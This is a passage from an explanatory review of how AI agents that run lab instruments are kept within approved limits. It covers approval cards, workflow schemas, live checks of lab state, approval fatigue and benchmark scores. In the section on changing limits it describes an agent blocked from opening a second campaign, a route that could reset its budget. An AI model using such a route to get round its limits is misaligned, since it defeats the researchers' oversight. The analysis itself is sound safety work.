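The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. The best well contained potassium permanganate at 4 equivalents and reached about 30 per cent of the theoretical yield. The best wells of the next three oxidant systems gave about 7 to 8 per cent as much product as the permanganate well, and were too close together to rank. A separate analysis in the manufacturer's software also put permanganate far ahead. Three chemists judged the agent's identification of the product to be consistent with the data, and the researchers confirmed it using a sample of the compound that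 they had made separately.

However, each condition was tested in only one well. As the permanganate loading rose, the amount of product went from 30 per cent of the best well's to 78, 27 and then 100 per cent. Repeat reactions would be needed to tell whether the dip to 27 per cent is real.

### How well the agent chose its wells

The researcher eventually asked for every well, so the physical campaign could not show whether the agent made good choices under a tight budget. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored data for any well the agent selected. They ran 23 campaigns with an agent built on Claude Opus 5, usually three for each budget.

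| Budget (injections) | Campaigns that identified the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 28 | 8 of 8 | 57% to 100% |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. A random order would reach that well at injection 14.5 on average, halfway through the plate. At 15 minutes per injection, the difference is nearly two hours of instrument time. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes in campaigns with budgets of 8 to 24 injections.

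Random order is easy to beat on a plate this regular. Suppose a chemist measures all six oxidants at one loading, then tries the best one at the other three loadings. Permanganate was ahead at every loading, so she would always have reached the best well by the ninth injection. If she chose the first loading and the order within each step at random, she would have needed 6.9 injections on average, about the same as the agent.

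The agent's instructions also asked for a control measurement and a ranking of the six systems, so it was not only trying to find the best well quickly. But Liu and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed schedule or a Bayesian optimizer, and they say the replay shows that the approach is feasible, not that it is more efficient.

The budget on the card also affected how the agent searched. When it had enough injections for every well, it went through the plate in order. Liu and colleagues conclude that an expert should set the budget deliberately and say in the objective whether speed or full coverage matters more.

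### Checking the whole workflow

The Toronto software checked one injection at a time. Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues argue in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (2026) that this is not enough when steps depend on each other. For example, one request might load a dataset and the next train a model on a column that the dataset doesn't contain. Each request is valid alone, but the sequence fails. Similarly, on a laboratory bench, requests to add diethyl ether and to heat the mixture to 60 °C may each be within the limits, although ether boils at about 35 °C.

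One proposal is to run a workflow only if all of it, including the links between steps, fits a schema. A user can discuss the goal freely with the model, which picks a workflow from an approved registry and fills in its parameters. The model can't invent a new workflow during the conversation. If a value is missing or of the wrong type, the system asks the user for it.

Strickland and colleagues based this on interviews with 18 experts from nine companies and one independent consultant, in industries such as food, packaging and specialty chemicals. The experts wanted to describe their goals in conversation, but wanted any computation that entered the scientific record to be repeatable.

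The researchers then rated 20 software systems from 1 to 5 on two scales. Execution determinism measures how strictly a system fixes and checks beforehand what will run, and conversational flexibility measures how directly ordinary language decides what runs. They conclude that no system is high on both. Their scores make this less clear, because Microsoft's Copilot Studio got 3.9 for determinism and 4.4 for flexibility, and OpenAI's tool-calling interface got about 4 for each. Both already require each call to fit a schema, and the remaining gap is mainly in checking whole workflows.

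This evidence warrants caution. Eight of the ten authors work for Intellegens, a company that sells machine-learning software, and they recruited the interviewees through its customer relationships. They acknowledge that this convenience sample may over-represent organizations already investing in machine learning. Language models from three families scored the 20 systems in 15 sessions. Their scores agreed closely, but this could be because the models drew on the same product documentation. The systems are mostly general tools for chat, programming and data processing, so the scores are weak evidence about laboratory robots.

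Strickland and colleagues have not tested their proposal. They say a prototype is under development and that measuring its use is the most urgent next step. Nobody yet knows how often the system would reject a reasonable request or how long users would spend filling in fields.

### Checking the state of the laboratory

A schema can be used to check that a temperature is within range, but not that the heater is working today. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system at the University of Michigan that checks both, described in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*. A scientist or an AI agent writes a declarative configuration, a file that describes the experiment without the commands each device needs. For example, the file might specify the volume a pump should dispense and the rate, but not the string of bytes sent to the pump.

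A compiler first checks the configuration for impossible values, missing capabilities and steps in the wrong order, then turns it into device operations. While the experiment runs, software checks each operation against a continuously updated record of the laboratory. It would allow a request to heat to 80 °C only if the heater is free, can safely reach that temperature and is within its calibration. A person who approves the campaign days earlier cannot know whether these conditions will be met.

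Yang and colleagues tested the system in a battery laboratory by measuring the conductivity of lithium sulfate solutions at six concentrations. The new configuration skipped the density and viscosity measurements that the laboratory's old scripts always made, which saved time and material. The results were consistent with published measurements. But the researchers defined the configuration themselves, without an agent, and gave no figures for the savings or the errors caught. The experiment shows that software can carry out a declared specification, but it didn't test whether a language model can write a good one.

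In the flow-chemistry campaign run by La Agente Óptima, a language model wrote the specification. As safeguards, an operator could inspect an example request and a technician checked the vials. These checks can catch different mistakes, since a remote operator can judge the chemistry but can't see a vial in the wrong slot.

The same campaign shows that a live check depends on the accuracy of the description it uses. The platform's general description listed the same range of light intensities as the operator's brief, so software that checked only that description would have accepted a request for 40 per cent, which the lamps could not provide.

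### Goals that do not fit the schema

A schema can only express what someone thought to include. Strickland and colleagues regard this as the main drawback of their proposal, because a system has to refuse any workflow missing from its registry or have the user write one. This may be a minor problem in established work. One of their interviewees estimated that about three-quarters of formulation work recombines known components with small variations, which a fixed list of ingredients and ranges can handle. New research is more likely to need something the list lacks, such as the third ingredient the agent recommended at the end of the contact-angle campaign.

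As one remedy, they suggest letting a language model draft new schema entries, subject to the same automatic checks. This would widen the range of possible experiments, but somebody would have to review each new entry as well as the specification that uses it.

Even when a specification includes a field, its value can be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues give the example of a 24-hour incubation. Some incubators need at least two hours to stabilize after the display reaches the set temperature, so the 24 hours could start at the command or after that wait. Centrifuge settings can also be ambiguous, because some machines take revolutions per minute and others take force. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, a sample 10 centimetres from the axis experiences about 1,000 times gravity, and one at 20 centimetres about 2,000 times. A chemist could approve "3,000" on a card without knowing how much force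 her sample would experience.

In the Toronto system, the objective was the most important part of the specification and fitted the schema least. Software could count injections, but the agent had to interpret the objective, which was written as a sentence. Approving the card still helped, because the researcher could see that sentence and correct it before the first campaign injection.

### When approval becomes a habit

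A person who sees the same approval button many times may stop reading what is above it. None of these groups measured how carefully people read what they approved, so the size of this problem in laboratories is unknown. It could arise easily when errors are rare. In the protein campaign that Smith and colleagues ran with GPT-5, two of the 480 plates had basic design errors that the automatic checks missed, so a biochemist who approved every plate without reading it would have been right 478 times.

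A single approval for a whole campaign avoids this repetition and lets the laboratory work overnight. If each injection had required consent, the Toronto campaign would have stopped at its first request after the researcher went to bed. But the person has to give that single approval before anyone has seen results from the campaign.

Several experts interviewed by Strickland and colleagues described a middle course, in which people check the first results by hand and relax oversight once the system has behaved consistently. This may work well for common mistakes, but it protects less well against rare ones. If a reviewer finds no fault in 240 plates, the 95 per cent upper limit on the fault rate is still $1 - 0.05^{1/240}$, or about 1.2 per cent. A rate that high would produce about three bad plates in the next 240, after the reviewer had stopped checking.

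People's attention is probably better spent on what software can't check, such as the wording of the objective and the values the model supplied without being asked. People can sometimes turn the errors they find into rules, as Smith and colleagues did when they changed their schema after GPT-5's mistake with the buffer.

Even a careful reader can miss what a specification leaves out. The operator in the flow-chemistry campaign had an example request to inspect, but the first run still failed, and the next problem was that nobody had specified the measurement type. On a form with a required field for it, the operator would have been asked.

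### Who may change the limits?

The Toronto agent could not change its own limits, but the researcher raised one without going through the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well on the plate and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their system.

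The change did no harm because the campaign used exactly 20 injections, which the original limit would have allowed. But anyone who later read only the approval card would have seen the wrong limit, and the same direct access could have been used to change the method or the list of wells. Enforcement therefore depends on control over the record that the software reads.

A better system would have treated the new limit as another draft and shown the researcher the old and new values side by side for approval. The approval need not take more than a few seconds. If it takes much longer, people under time pressure will keep bypassing it.

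Some changes to a specification need more scrutiny than others. Lowering the maximum ethanol content in the contact-angle campaign removed mixtures that the robot could not make, while adding reagents to the GPT-5 campaign allowed mixtures that no one had reviewed. A laboratory could let software accept a narrower range automatically and require a person's approval for a wider one. Narrowing can still exclude the best settings, so the log should record it. A change of objective is harder to classify because it leaves the permitted experiments the same but alters which ones the system prefers.

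An agent might also try to get new limits by starting a new campaign. Two of the 12 refusals in Toronto stopped the agent from creating a second campaign on the same plate, which would have given one experiment two sets of limits. The agent was probably just repeating a step. But an agent could exceed its budget if each new campaign reset it, so the software has to count usage across campaigns as well as within them.

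### Valid requests that miss the aim

A request can pass every check and still be the wrong experiment. In *BioProAgent*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write instructions for automated biology equipment and tested them in simulation. One score measures whether the instructions respect the hardware's limits, such as a centrifuge's maximum speed, and another measures whether the values match those in a reference answer. All the methods in this table used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the scores run from 0 to 1.

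| Method | Respects hardware limits | Values match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 0.996 | 0.287 |
| ReAct, an agent that alternates reasoning and actions | 0.210 | 0.103 |
| AutoGPT, an agent that plans its own steps | 0.911 | 0.468 |
| BioProAgent, which checks and corrects its instructions | 0.956 | 0.610 |

Asking the model directly produced the instructions most likely to stay within the limits, but fewer than a third of the values matched the reference. Accuracy was much better with BioProAgent's rule checks and corrections, though about four values in ten still differed. Some of those could be reasonable alternatives, since a protocol may work at more than one temperature, but the rule checks would have accepted them whether or not they were reasonable.

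BioProAgent's designers also claim that the chance of an unsafe action is close to zero if the list of hardware limits is complete and the system matches the words in a request to the right device. If the model selects the wrong centrifuge, a speed can be within that machine's limits but wrong for the sample.

The Toronto screen shows how much can depend on the objective. The oxidant systems based on hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, consumed nearly all the starting material but made far less product than permanganate. If the card had asked for the highest conversion, which sounds like a sensible aim, the agent could have stayed within every limit, measured accurately and still recommended a poor oxidant. Software checks would have had no basis for rejecting that objective, just as they had none for rejecting the green score in the flow-chemistry campaign. A chemist who read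 the card might have caught the mistake if she knew that p-toluidine can oxidize into other compounds.

Hazards raise the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues say their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is dangerous. They suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to review the limits before a person approves them. Yang and colleagues note that the risk of spinning an infectious sample depends on what is in the tube and whether the rotor is sealed, information a centrifuge's software does not normally have. A laboratory could require both facts in the request, but someone would still have to check that the rotor was sealed.
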